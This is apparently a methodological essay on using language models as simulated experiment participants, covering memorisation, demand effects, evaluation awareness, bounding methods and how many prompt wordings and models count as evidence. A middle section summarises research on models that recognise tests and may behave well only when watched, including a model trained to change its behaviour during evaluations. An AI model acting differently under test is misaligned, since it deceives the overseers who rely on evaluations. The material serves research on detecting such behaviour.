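The DOI alone also revealed little. Always answering "positive" would have been right 58.4% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for Gemini and Claude, 57% to 69%, includes that figure. With the titles, the models were right 79% to 88% of the time, although few titles can have given away the result, since only 13 needed editing. The models may have memorised some of the trials. They may also have learned which drugs later became standard treatments, which would be enough for a good guess without memory of the trial itself.

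These results are reassuring for anyone who wants a model to extract a finding from a document, but less so for an experiment on judgement, because a vignette about a cyclist, unlike an abstract, doesn't contain the answer. The title-only version is the better parallel. When the text left the question open, the models successfully drew on what they had learned in training.

Researchers can adapt the idea to judgements by keeping most of the wording and changing its meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that slight rewordings that greatly changed the meaning produced notable discrepancies between models and people, even for CENTAUR, a model further trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. In the cyclist case, a researcher could replace "90% of cyclists use lights" with "90% of cyclists ride without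 lights". A model that raised its rating in both cases would be responding to the familiar story or to the number 90.

### What the remedies can miss

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) was an early study to try new content. It simulated four classic experiments with GPT models, with new material for three of them. One was Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter told subjects to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. The new version described a different destructive act. Another experiment used garden-path sentences, which are grammatical but mislead the reader at first, such as "The old man the boat". The largest model reproduced the human findings in both experiments and in the ultimatum game, where people often reject an unfair share of money.

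In the last experiment, Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants to estimate general facts. Recent models, including GPT-4, gave exact answers for most of the participants, even on obscure questions such as the melting point of aluminium. Aher and colleagues had written the questions themselves, but the answers were still in the training data. An experimental treatment could hardly have changed these answers, because the model was recalling the same number in almost every session.

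New content prevents a model from relying on familiar wording, and the fall in Llama 3.3 70B's conformity on Bose's novel task shows that this can matter a great deal. But the model can still apply an abstract pattern. Someone who knows only that Milgram's subjects obeyed can predict obedience in a new story with an authority figure and a victim. An effect that persists with new content may therefore still come from recall of an abstract pattern.

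A model can't have memorised the results of studies run after its training cutoff, but it may have memorised similar results from the previous fifty years. The researcher also has to check when the study's plan became public, because a registered hypothesis can reveal the expected direction of the effect before any data exist. Changing the outcome reported in the text tests whether the model follows the text when it supplies an answer, but is less informative about what the model does when the text supplies none.

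The easiest check is to test for verbatim recall. A researcher gives the model the first half of a published vignette and sees whether it can produce the second half, or asks it for the title of the paper, as Wu and colleagues did. A correct answer proves that the model has stored something, but not that this influences its ratings. A model that fails may still have stored Jaeger's finding without being able to reproduce a sentence of his article.

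### A test that could separate them

To test for an abstract pattern, researchers need an experiment in which people don't follow it. They could save a copy of an open model, so that nobody can update it, and then write negligence cases in which common practice is a poor guide to care. For instance, 90% of the town's cyclists might use lights only because a shop gave them away last week. Other cases would keep an ordinary custom, and a new group of people would judge both kinds of case.

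Suppose common practice raised people's ratings by 5 points in the ordinary cases and not at all in the cases with free lights. A model whose ratings rose by 5 points in both would be applying the textbook finding where it doesn't hold. If the model's effect also disappeared in the cases with free lights, memory of Jaeger's result couldn't explain the disappearance. The researchers would need many such cases, with exceptions that the earlier literature doesn't predict, and should check that the ratings are not all near the end of the scale.

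A more expensive test would be to train two copies of a small model on the same text, except that researchers would remove from one copy's data every account they could find of how custom affects judgements of negligence. If both copies showed the same effect, the model could have learned it from ordinary talk about blame. If only the copy trained on those accounts showed it, the effect would come from memorised social science, which subtracting one condition from the other in fresh sessions could not have revealed.

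## Whether a session that sees one condition can still guess what is wanted

A model in a fresh session does not see the other condition, but it may still work out from its own prompt which answer the researcher hopes for, even if it has memorised nothing about negligence research. Possible cues include an oddly exact percentage, a scale from 0 to 10 or an opening line about a survey.

Researchers can separately measure the effect of seeing the other conditions and the effect of cues in a prompt that suggest what is wanted. Comparing a model's answers when it gets the questions together and in separate sessions shows how seeing the other conditions changes them. Adding a cue to randomly chosen prompts, with every session kept separate, shows the effect of that cue alone.

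### Two candidates with the same adjectives

Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, asked three chatbots to judge 200 pairs of job candidates. The candidates in each pair were described with the same six adjectives, three favourable and three unfavourable, and differed only in whether the favourable or unfavourable ones came first. In one experiment, each chatbot saw both candidates in a single prompt and chose one to interview. In the other, it rated each candidate from 1 to 5 in a separate prompt, and Hämäläinen compared the two ratings.

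| | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together: chose the one with favourable words first | 65.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Together: chose the one with unfavourable words first | 31% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Together: no preference or refused | 3.5% | 5% | 100% |
| Apart: higher rating with favourable words first | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Apart: higher rating with unfavourable words first | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
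| Apart: equal ratings | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

When Claude saw both candidates in the same prompt, it refused to choose between them, giving as its reason that they had the same characteristics in a different order. When it rated the candidates separately, the two ratings differed in 22.5% of pairs. Seeing both conditions therefore hid an effect of word order rather than creating one, which fits Orne's warning that subjects who work out an experiment's purpose may bias their answers against the expected result. When GPT-4o saw both candidates together, it usually chose the one whose favourable words came first, but in about 71% of the pairs where its separate ratings differed, it rated the other candidate higher.

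The two experiments also asked for different kinds of answer, so we can't attribute all of the difference in their results to the shared prompt. A slight preference can decide every choice between two candidates and still disappear when the model rounds its ratings to whole numbers. Rounding doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o's preference reversed, but having to choose might. Asking for two ratings from 1 to 5 in one prompt would have made the comparison cleaner.

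### Ratings with earlier ratings in view

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, kept the question more constant. They asked models how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They presented the sums in three arrangements: each in its own prompt, one at a time with the earlier trials and answers still in view, or all in one prompt. Two models, gpt-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, were tested in all three. They then repeated the experiment with percentage changes in share prices.

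The curve used to describe the ratings sets the strength of feeling equal to β·x^ρ, where x is the size of the gain or loss. A £10 win gets ten times the rating of a £1 win if the exponent ρ is 1, but only about 1.6 times the rating if ρ is 0.2 (10^0.2 ≈ 1.58). The table gives the range of exponents for the two models.

| What the model saw | ρ, gambling | ρ, share prices |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome per prompt | 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 |
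| One at a time, earlier trials in view | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 |
| All outcomes in one prompt | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

When each sum was in a separate prompt, the models rated small and large wins almost the same, and rated gains more strongly than equal losses. With all the sums in one gambling prompt, the ratings were almost proportional to the money. The gap between gains and losses disappeared in gpt-5-nano and slightly reversed in Kimi K2.5.

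Putting everything in one prompt also makes the answer a list, which could by itself encourage a model to spread out its ratings. Keeping earlier trials in view provides better evidence because the model still gives one answer at a time, although its prompts are longer. In the gambling experiment, the earlier trials also included choices between gambles.

A change in the ratings is not necessarily a demand effect. A model that sees other sums can compare them without any idea of what the researchers hope to find. The system prompt also told the model that it was a participant in a decision-making study. This was the cue most likely to suggest a study, and it was present in every gambling prompt, including those in fresh sessions.

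A fresh session is also not always the right comparison with people. Marks and Vollberg adapted their gambling task from an experiment in which people rated one outcome after another and could remember the earlier ones. Reproducing that experiment arguably means leaving the earlier ratings in the context. Removing them keeps the ratings from influencing each other, but differences from the human results may then come from the changed procedure rather than the model.

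Comparing two models tested under different designs cannot isolate the effect of the design, which requires changing the design while keeping the model the same. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, repeated twelve language experiments with ChatGPT and Vicuna, a small open model. They gave ChatGPT many trials per session, because sessions were sometimes hard to get at the time, and gave Vicuna one trial per session. ChatGPT reproduced the human pattern in ten experiments and Vicuna in seven. The shared sessions could have helped ChatGPT, but the models also differed in size and training, and Cai and colleagues attribute the gap to those differences. Some of the effects they studied, such as the tendency to reuse a recent sentence structure, are themselves carryover, so the session has to contain the earlier sentence.

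### From twenty personality questions to one

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied the number of questions per session from 1 to 20. They split a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) into batches and opened a new session for each batch. They also tested a cue in a session with only one question.

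GPT-4's answers became more flattering as the number of personality items per session grew. On a scale from 1 to 5, its score for conscientiousness rose from 3.25 with one item per session to 4.20 with twenty, and neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift across the five traits was 0.82 points, or 1.20 times the standard deviation among people. Rewording the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference. Reversing the wording of every item roughly halved the shift, so a habit of agreeing with statements can't explain all of it.

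Salecha and colleagues think models give more desirable answers when they recognise a personality test. In a separate check, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified five random items as coming from a personality survey with over 90% accuracy, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5. But recognition doesn't predict the shift in answers well. When the number of items rose from one to ten, GPT-3.5's scores moved by 0.34 points, while those of the two Claude 3 models moved by 0.22 and 0.41. A model that sees several items may also adjust its answers to fit one another, without recognising a test.

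Salecha and colleagues also gave GPT-4 one item per session. When they told it that it was completing a Big Five survey, its answers shifted about as much as they did when it saw five items together. It had no other item to be consistent with, so the added information itself caused the shift. Even though a fresh session removed the clues in the other items, one statement about the survey produced a similar effect.

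The scores from single items don't necessarily show GPT-4's real personality, because several are close to 3, the middle of the scale, which a model might also choose if it had no basis for an answer. The models were from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones may respond more or less strongly.

The answer format can also be a cue. Wang and colleagues gave four models five decisions from economic games and found that replacing an open answer with a list of 21 options significantly changed the result in 55% of the comparisons. They warn that options may remind a model of its training text or help it infer the purpose of the experiment. But the options also restricted which numbers the models could give, so the change alone doesn't show that the models inferred the purpose.

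### Recognising a study and reacting to it

A prompt can reveal its purpose without a label. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 studies that used language models to simulate social behaviour. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, received only the instructions from each study and had to infer its goal. They succeeded in 65.2% of cases, and in about 95% when the study used a bargaining game such as the ultimatum game. In an earlier pilot with 39 papers and older models, the figure was 50.8%. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the increase to more capable models, but the pilot covered a different set of studies, which could explain part of the increase.

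These figures show what models can infer when asked to. The request itself reveals that there is a goal to find, and a model that is only rating a cyclist may never look for one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) raises the same objection to asking a model whether an exchange is a test, because the model's reply doesn't show whether it recognised the test while answering the original prompt.

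Safety researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It particularly interests them because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass the test and still cause harm in use. One way to measure it is to search the model's reasoning and answers for remarks about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because such remarks were so frequent. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that a model called Beam makes these remarks at similar rates in safety tests and in ordinary use, except in the tests that try to trick it into breaking its rules. The report acknowledges that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

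Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to distinguish tests from ordinary use. But a model may represent this distinction without acting on it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), an overview of research on the inner workings of models, cites experiments suggesting that a model's ability to detect a test can vary partly independently of its tendency to change its behaviour in response.

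The direction of the change is also hard to predict. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model that recognised the negligence experiment might exaggerate the effect of custom to match the published result, or suppress it to appear impartial.

Experimenters probably can't entirely prevent models from recognising a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that many safety tests use high-stakes tasks that models probably don't perform in practice yet, so a model could reasonably suspect a test. A request to rate an unlit cyclist's negligence from 0 to 10 could also raise suspicion, because few people ask for such a rating outside research.

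Changing whether a model recognises an evaluation is more informative than classifying its remarks afterwards. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints (notes about the kind of data a program uses) to its code only during evaluations. When they adjusted its internal activity to resemble its activity in ordinary use, it added fewer type hints. Recognising the evaluation was therefore a cause of the behaviour, but only because the researchers had trained the model to connect the two. The result doesn't show how strong the connection is in other models.

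Researchers can test for such a connection in any model by changing the prompt, without access to the model's internal activity. Salecha and colleagues did this with the statement about the survey, and Bose did it with the name of the conformity experiment. In both cases, the cue changed the answers even though the model saw only one condition.

### Pushing the answers in both directions

Researchers who can't find out what subjects have guessed can instead tell them which result is expected. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) did this in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people in total. In an investment game, for instance, some participants read that the researchers expected people given these instructions to invest more than they normally would, while others read that the researchers expected them to invest less. If these statements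 influence people more than any hint in the ordinary instructions does, the average that people would choose without any hint lies between the averages of the two groups.

Random assignment doesn't remove the need for such a check, because the condition itself can create the demand. Let a stand for the answer without demand and a_L for the answer subjects actually give. The observed treatment effect is then

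a_L(B) − a_L(A) = [a(B) − a(A)] + [a_L(B) − a(B)] − [a_L(A) − a(A)].

The first bracket is the true effect, and the other two are the demand effects in conditions B and A. The demand effects cancel only if they are equal. De Quidt and colleagues give the example of a man who would share $4 of his $10 with a stranger whether or not the stranger knew about his choice. If he thinks the researcher wants him to be generous in one condition and selfish in the other, he may give $5 in the first and $0 in the second. The true effect is zero, but the researcher finds a difference of $5.

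To bound a treatment effect, the researcher combines opposite pushes. If a+ is the average after a push upwards and a− the average after a push downwards, the true effect lies between

a−(B) − a+(A) and a+(B) − a−(A).

The mild statements had little effect on participants. Across eleven tasks, the difference between an upward and a downward push averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks it was not statistically significant. A stronger version, which told participants they would be doing the researchers a favour, produced an average difference of 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06. Even with this version, the bounds on the effect of performance pay on effort excluded zero.

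The same method works with a model in fresh sessions. A researcher can add a line to some of the cyclist prompts saying that people who read this case are expected to rate the cyclist higher, or lower, than they normally would. The invented averages below describe a steady model, which hardly reacts to the line, and a compliant one, which reacts strongly.

| Added line | Steady, 10% | Steady, 90% | Compliant, 10% | Compliant, 90% |
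|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects lower ratings | 4.6 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| None | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Expects higher ratings | 5.3 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

Without the line, both models show an effect of 2 points. For the steady model, the bounds run from 6.5 − 5.3 = 1.2 to 7.4 − 4.6 = 2.8, so if the method's assumptions hold, demand can't explain the whole effect. For the compliant model, they run from 4.0 − 8.0 = −4.0 to 8.5 − 3.0 = 5.5. The compliant model may have no demand effect here, but the bounds are too wide to rule out a large one.

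### Whether the bounds hold for a model

Developers train commercial models to follow instructions, so many of these models may resemble the compliant model. The bounds for them would then be wide, which is unhelpful but not misleading. If one of the method's assumptions fails, the method can produce narrow bounds that don't contain the true effect, which would be worse.

This method assumes that subjects move in the direction of the push, or at least not against it. De Quidt and colleagues found strong support for this assumption in people. A model might move against the push if its developers have trained it to resist pressure from users and it treats the added line as pressure. Sessions without the line help to detect this, because their average should lie between the other two if the assumption holds.

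The push also has to be stronger than any cue already in the prompt. Suppose a model would give the cyclist a 5 in the 90% condition if it didn't recognise the experiment, but it does and gives an 8. A line predicting lower ratings brings this down to 7, and a line predicting higher ones raises it to 9. The bounds are then 7 and 9, which don't include the 5, and a researcher couldn't detect the mistake from the three averages. A more forceful line might bring the lower bound below 5, but it would also widen the bounds.

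With a model, the hardest assumption to defend is that the added line about the researchers' expectations changes only the model's belief about what they want. A person who reads that the researchers expect higher ratings still has their own opinion of the cyclist, but a model may treat the expectation as information about the case, since people who rate a cyclist harshly perhaps do so because the cyclist was unusually careless. It may also read the line as an instruction about how to use the scale. In either case, the line has changed the question, and the answers given with it need not bound the answer the model would give without it.

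De Quidt and colleagues also consider pushing both conditions in the same direction, so that subjects in each have similar beliefs about what the researcher wants. The steady model shows effects of 2.1 points after the upward push and 1.9 after the downward one, close to the original 2. The compliant model shows only 0.5 and 1.0, because obeying the line leaves custom less influence on its rating. If a model's effect shrinks like this, the line probably changes more than the model's beliefs about the researcher.

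Researchers should report the bounds for a model in points on the rating scale. Standard deviations make sense for people, who differ a lot from one another, but repeated answers from one model often vary little. If the standard deviation is only 0.2 points, a shift of 0.4 points is 2 standard deviations and looks enormous.

For some questions, a response to the user's wishes isn't an error. De Quidt and colleagues observe that an experimenter may stand in for a real authority, such as an employer, whose wishes would also influence people's behaviour outside the experiment. Likewise, a model's tendency to please the user may belong in the result if the researcher is studying the model rather than using it to simulate people.

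### Cover stories, filler details and guesses

Researchers can also try to make the purpose of the study harder to guess by using a cover story, which gives the model an ordinary reason for the question, such as an insurer's request for an opinion on a claim. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models tend not to express less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly, but do express them in response to indirect prompts with more context. A suitable cover story may therefore reduce the pressure to give a respectable answer. It can also change what counts as a good answer. For example, the price of bicycle lights might seem more relevant when an insurer is asking, because insurers care about money. Assigning several stories at random would show whether the effect of custom depends on which story is used.

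For questionnaires, another remedy is to remove the flattering option. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) pairs statements that are similarly desirable but describe different personality traits, and asks the model to choose between them. This is harder with a negligence rating, because a higher number is always a harsher judgement.

Filler details make the percentage being tested, here the share of cyclists with lights, less conspicuous. Cai and colleagues mixed unrelated trials into ChatGPT's sessions to hide what they were testing, but a session with a single question has room for fillers only inside the story. The prompt could mention the town's population and the share of its cyclists who ride a red bicycle. These fillers may also influence the rating, because Gui and Toubia found that extra details can receive too much weight. Researchers can test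 for this by changing the share of red bicycles at random from 10% to 90%. If the rating rises as much as it does when the share of cyclists with lights changes, the model is probably reacting to any prominent percentage and not to custom.

The researcher can also use a separate session to ask the model what the study is testing. This takes little effort, can't affect the ratings, and closely resembles what Orne recommended for people. The researcher can show the model one condition at a time and ask which rating the study's designers hope for. If the model names a high rating for the 90% version and a low one for the 10% version, demand could produce the whole effect. If it names a high rating for both, the demand effects may at least partly cancel. Some prompts should have no hypothesis behind them, because a model may offer a plausible guess about any text.

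A correct guess shows that the prompt reveals the study's purpose, but it doesn't show that this changed the ratings. With people, researchers can check whether those who guessed correctly also showed a larger effect. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 experiment in which Orne found the effect only in subjects who could state the hypothesis. This check isn't possible when one session guesses and another rates. Researchers could instead ask for the guess at the end of the rating session, but the model could then base its guess on the rating it had just given.

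### Randomising what the model can notice

None of these precautions replaces an experiment that varies the cues. A researcher could write new negligence cases and present each one either as a survey or as an ordinary request from someone who has to deal with the accident. Each session would see 10% or 90%, with a line predicting higher ratings, a line predicting lower ratings, or neither. This makes twelve groups for each case. If the effect of custom were 2.4 points in the survey and 1.9 in the ordinary request, the survey wording would account for the difference of 0.5. If the effect appeared only in the survey, it would be a reaction to the survey wording, and the researcher couldn't expect it in ordinary use.

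To measure the influence of the other condition, the researcher could add sessions that already contain one question and its answer. In half of them, the earlier question would be the same case with the other percentage. In the rest, it would be an unrelated case of similar length. The researcher would write the earlier answer, using the same rating scale and the same number in every session. The model could then compare the percentages in only half of the sessions, but all of them would have the same answer format and similar amounts of text. The existing comparisons did not match sessions in this way.

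With an open model, researchers could also adjust the internal activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examines how this activity affects the text that six open models generate. If custom had the same effect after researchers suppressed this activity, recognition of a test would be a less likely explanation. The model might still treat the percentage as a hint without recognising the exchange as a test, so researchers would also need the random changes to the prompt.

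## How much evidence thousands of sessions contain

The twelve-group experiment on the cyclist would be cheap to run. A script could collect 1,000 answers for each group overnight, and the averages would look extremely precise. Arbel regards this as a strength of the method. His negligence replication has a larger sample than Jaeger's original study, and he takes this as a sign that silicon trials can generate large samples cheaply. Whether 12,000 sessions count as a large sample depends on what is being sampled.

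### What repetition measures

When a researcher sends the same prompt to the same model 1,000 times, every answer is drawn from the same probability distribution. Suppose the model rates the cyclist 6 in 60% of sessions and 7 in the other 40%, so the true average is 6.40. The standard error of the estimated average (its typical distance from the true average) is 0.049 with 100 sessions and 0.0049 with 10,000. More sessions bring the estimate closer to 6.40, but they provide no information about how the model would rate the cyclist if the prompt were worded differently, if he had hit a parked car, or if another company had trained the model.

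Once the prompt, weights and settings are fixed, knowing one answer doesn't help to predict the next, so the draws are independent. But they aren't equivalent to independent human subjects, who have different upbringings, so that testing another hundred reveals more about people in general. A hundred sessions with one prompt differ only in their random draws. Running more of them gives a very good estimate of how that model answers that prompt, but doesn't show how much answers vary across prompts or models.

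At temperature 0, nearly every session gives the same response, so 5,000 sessions contain hardly more information than one. The usual formula then gives a standard error close to zero because of the temperature setting, so the small error isn't evidence of a precise estimate.

Repeating a whole experiment with the same prompts also can't show whether other prompts would give the same results. Feng and colleagues ran each version of their decision experiments three times and found correlations above 0.99 between the runs, so they report only the first. Their results were also consistent at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Random variation in the model's responses therefore can't explain their findings, but a different version of the instructions might still have produced different ones.

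### One wording or twenty

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the average effect of custom over all reasonable wordings of the cyclist's accident. The true effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of σ_w, and individual ratings within one wording and condition have a standard deviation of σ.

With n sessions per condition, each condition's average has a variance of σ²/n. The difference between two such averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. The effect found with one wording also includes that wording's own deviation from the overall effect, which adds σ_w². Averaging over W wordings divides both parts by W, so the standard error is

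√(σ_w²/W + 2σ²/(Wn)).

Increasing n reduces only the second part. The table uses invented values of σ_w = 0.8 and σ = 1.5 on the scale from 0 to 10.

| Wordings | Sessions per condition for each | Total sessions | Standard error from sampling alone | Full standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 5 | 200 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 50 | 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
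| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

With one wording, going from 100 sessions to 10,000 barely improves the estimate of the effect over all wordings. Using twenty wordings, with 50 sessions per condition for each, reduces the standard error from 0.80 to 0.19 with a fifth of the 10,000 sessions. If a researcher found an effect of 1 point with one wording and 10,000 sessions, the usual 95% interval would be 1 ± 0.06. For the effect over all wordings, the interval should be about 1 ± 1.6, which includes zero.

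The standard deviation σ_w measures how much the effect varies between wordings. The effect may vary less than the ratings do, because subtracting one condition's ratings from the other's removes anything a wording adds equally to both. A wording that makes the percentage more prominent changes the effect itself, so subtraction can't correct for it.

For a fixed number of sessions, the most precise design would use a new wording for every pair of sessions, but good wordings take time to write and check. If preparing one wording takes as many resources as running k sessions, the best number of sessions per condition for each wording is (σ/σ_w)·√k. With the values above and k = 1,000, this is about 59, so 50 is a sensible choice. If another model can write acceptable variations with almost no resources, the best design uses many more wordings and only a few sessions for each.

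The researcher can simply calculate one effect for each of the 20 wordings and treat the effects as 20 observations. If their variance is 0.73, their standard deviation is 0.85, and dividing this by √20 gives the standard error of 0.19. Sampling accounts for 2 × 1.5²/50 = 0.09 of the variance. The remaining 0.64 comes from real differences between wordings, so σ_w is 0.8. A researcher with only one wording can't estimate σ_w, however many sessions they run.

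Testing one wording is enough when only that wording matters. For example, an insurer might send the same prompt with every claim and want to know only how the model responds to that prompt, so the standard error of 0.03 would be the right one.

### Wording in published experiments

According to Bose, Pagliaro's *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2026) tested eleven biases in eight models with paired control and treatment prompts, and separated statistical uncertainty from uncertainty due to the wording of the prompt. Wording contributed more for most biases. Many fairly large effects were significant in an analysis of individual trials but not in a conservative test that compared prompt variants.

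For example, suppose five wordings have effects of −0.3, 0.2, 0.9, 1.5 and 1.7, with 1,000 sessions per condition for each wording and σ again at 1.5. The average effect is 0.8. If we count only sampling error, the standard error is 0.03 and the average is 27 standard errors from zero. If we treat each wording as one observation, the standard error is 0.38 and the result isn't significant (p ≈ 0.10). The sessions are convincing evidence that these five wordings have a positive average effect, but a different five might not have one.

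A test with so few wordings can easily miss a real effect, so failing to find a bias doesn't mean that it is absent. The study should have included more wordings. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) comes closer to having enough. It covers eight biases and 45 models, using 220 scenarios written by psychologists and a program that generates different prompts from a small set of templates. It analyses more than 2.8 million responses, or roughly 280 per scenario and model. For a claim about a typical scenario, the number of scenarios matters much more than the number of responses, and each bias has about 27 scenarios on average. Prompts from the same template may also share the same peculiarities, so generating more of them is less useful than writing new templates.

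The choice of wordings matters as well as their number. In the same study, more detailed prompts improved models' resistance to bias by up to 14.9% in most cases. Twenty short prompts would therefore give a precise estimate for short prompts, but that estimate could be wrong for long ones. A change in wording can also have opposite effects on different biases. In *CogBias* (2026), instructions meant to reduce bias greatly reduced the tendency to pick an answer because of its position in a list, but slightly worsened accuracy on the tasks that tested biases of judgement. So a σ_w estimated for one effect may be a poor guide to another.

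Adding more prompt wordings doesn't remove an error they all share. Seryakov, a former CERN physicist who studies AI behaviour, distinguishes statistical error from systematic uncertainty, meaning hidden biases in an experiment's design, and argues that researchers too often leave out the second. If all the cyclist prompts introduce the question as a survey, any effect of that framing stays in the average, whether there are 20 prompts or 2,000.

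### Four accident cases

An experiment can reword the description of one accident or use a new scenario with a different accident. Results usually vary more between scenarios than between wordings, and many claims depend on more than one scenario. For example, "Models respond to custom in negligence cases" covers cases involving trucks, hay fires and cyclists.

Arbel's negligence experiment has 5,529 answers but only four vignettes, all from Jaeger. For the effect of common practice with personas, Arbel reports a p-value of 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰¹. This is overwhelming evidence that his models responded to the percentage in these four cases, but weaker evidence that they would in a fifth. If the vignettes are treated as the observations and all four show an effect in the same direction, a one-sided sign test gives p = 1/16 = 0.0625, however many sessions are run. A test that also used the sizes of the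 effects could give a lower p-value if the four were similar.

The effect of common practice was large and would probably still appear in a stricter analysis, but the claim that common practice matters more than cost is less certain. Arbel finds that the effect of common practice was larger than that of cost by about 4.81 points on average, with a 95% interval from 4.16 to 5.45. If this difference varied between accident cases with a standard deviation of 3 points, its standard error would be 3/√4 = 1.5, and with only four cases the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 9.6. The 3 points are invented, but anyone can calculate the difference in each of the four cases from his public data.

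Bose is more cautious about sample size, and describes the calls in PsyAgentBench as hierarchical because they are grouped by task, condition, random seed and question. Bose calculates the intervals separately for each condition and acknowledges that the analysis doesn't yet account for similarities between calls in the same group.

Correlation between answers can greatly reduce the evidence they contain. Suppose 160 answers consist of 20 answers to each of eight questions, and answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ = 0.3. The variance of the average is then 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7 times what it would be with 160 unrelated answers. The sample contains about as much evidence as 24 unrelated answers, and the margin of error for a rate of 50% grows from about 8 percentage points to 20. The jump in conformity from 0% to 83.3% when the prompt named the experiment would still be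 clear, but a difference of 10 points would not.

### Seven models out of eight

In his consent experiment, Arbel counts models instead of sessions, which is much stricter. Seven of the eight models moved in the same direction as people. If each model were equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, the probability of at least seven matching people would be (8 + 1)/2⁸ = 9/256, or about 0.035.

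The weak point is the assumption that the models are independent. Companies train their models on overlapping text, so several models can learn the same thing from the same pages. Their agreement is then not independent confirmation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that something in the shared text pushes all eight models in the same direction, with either direction equally likely, and that otherwise they move independently. This small amount of dependence raises the probability of at least seven successes from 0.035 to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.035 = 0.128, which makes the result unremarkable.

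Some evidence suggests that related models behave alike. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) measured 30 biases in 20 models and found groups of models with similar bias profiles. Some of these models were from the same family, such as Google's Gemma, and some were of comparable size. Arbel chose models from eight companies, which should reduce the dependence between models but can't eliminate it.

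The experiment without personas doesn't provide a second independent count either. Seven of the eight models again moved in the human direction on consent, but this time the exception was GPT-5 Chat rather than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arbel concludes that the failures came from particular combinations of model and prompt. The effect of each therefore depends on the other, so a study needs several models and several prompts to find out how they combine.

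Arbel also pooled the eight models in a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows each model to have its own true effect. Consent was about 0.4 points higher for the lie about points than for the lie about the product, and the interval excluded zero with and without personas. The meta-analysis uses the sizes of the effects, which the sign test ignores, but it still treats the models as independent, and all its data come from one story about a shop.

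Other studies draw general conclusions from fewer models. Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, reports that models condemn people who use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, although the models use it themselves. The five experiments had 48 conditions and more than 5,000 trials, or over 100 per condition on average. That is ample for describing what GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in two versions of one task, but the title's claim is about language models in general, and the experiments tested only those two.

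### What personas add

A persona changes the prompt, so it adds more than another random draw would. If 100 personas rate the cyclist in both conditions, the researcher can see whether the effect of custom depends on the description of the juror. Let σ_p be the standard deviation of the effect between personas, and P the number of personas. If personas and wordings vary independently, the variance of the estimated effect becomes

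σ_w²/W + σ_p²/P + 2σ²/N,

where N is the total number of sessions per condition. With σ_p = 1, 100 personas, 5,000 sessions per condition and one wording of the accident, the standard error is 0.81. The personas have reduced their own contribution to almost nothing, but the full 0.64 from the wording remains.

Personas also don't reproduce the variety of real people. Feng and colleagues gave each of three models 40 personas based on the gender, race, age and academic background of real participants. In one task, each persona acted as the seller in 60 rounds of an auction and set a reserve price, the lowest it would accept, in each round. This gave 2,400 prices per model to compare with 2,400 from people.

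| | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.31 | 23.25 | 5.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.37 | 8.44 | 2.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.22 | 7.60 | 2.96 |
| GPT-4o | 16.12 | 11.68 | 1.43 |

Entropy is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more values. An entropy of 5.08 bits corresponds to about 34 equally common prices, and 1.43 bits to fewer than three. GPT-4o had the largest standard deviation of the three models but the lowest entropy, presumably because it alternated between a few widely separated prices. Telling the models to seek or avoid risk changed their prices in predictable ways but didn't make them as varied as people's. Showing them real participants' records brought the variety closer to that of people, but didn't match it.

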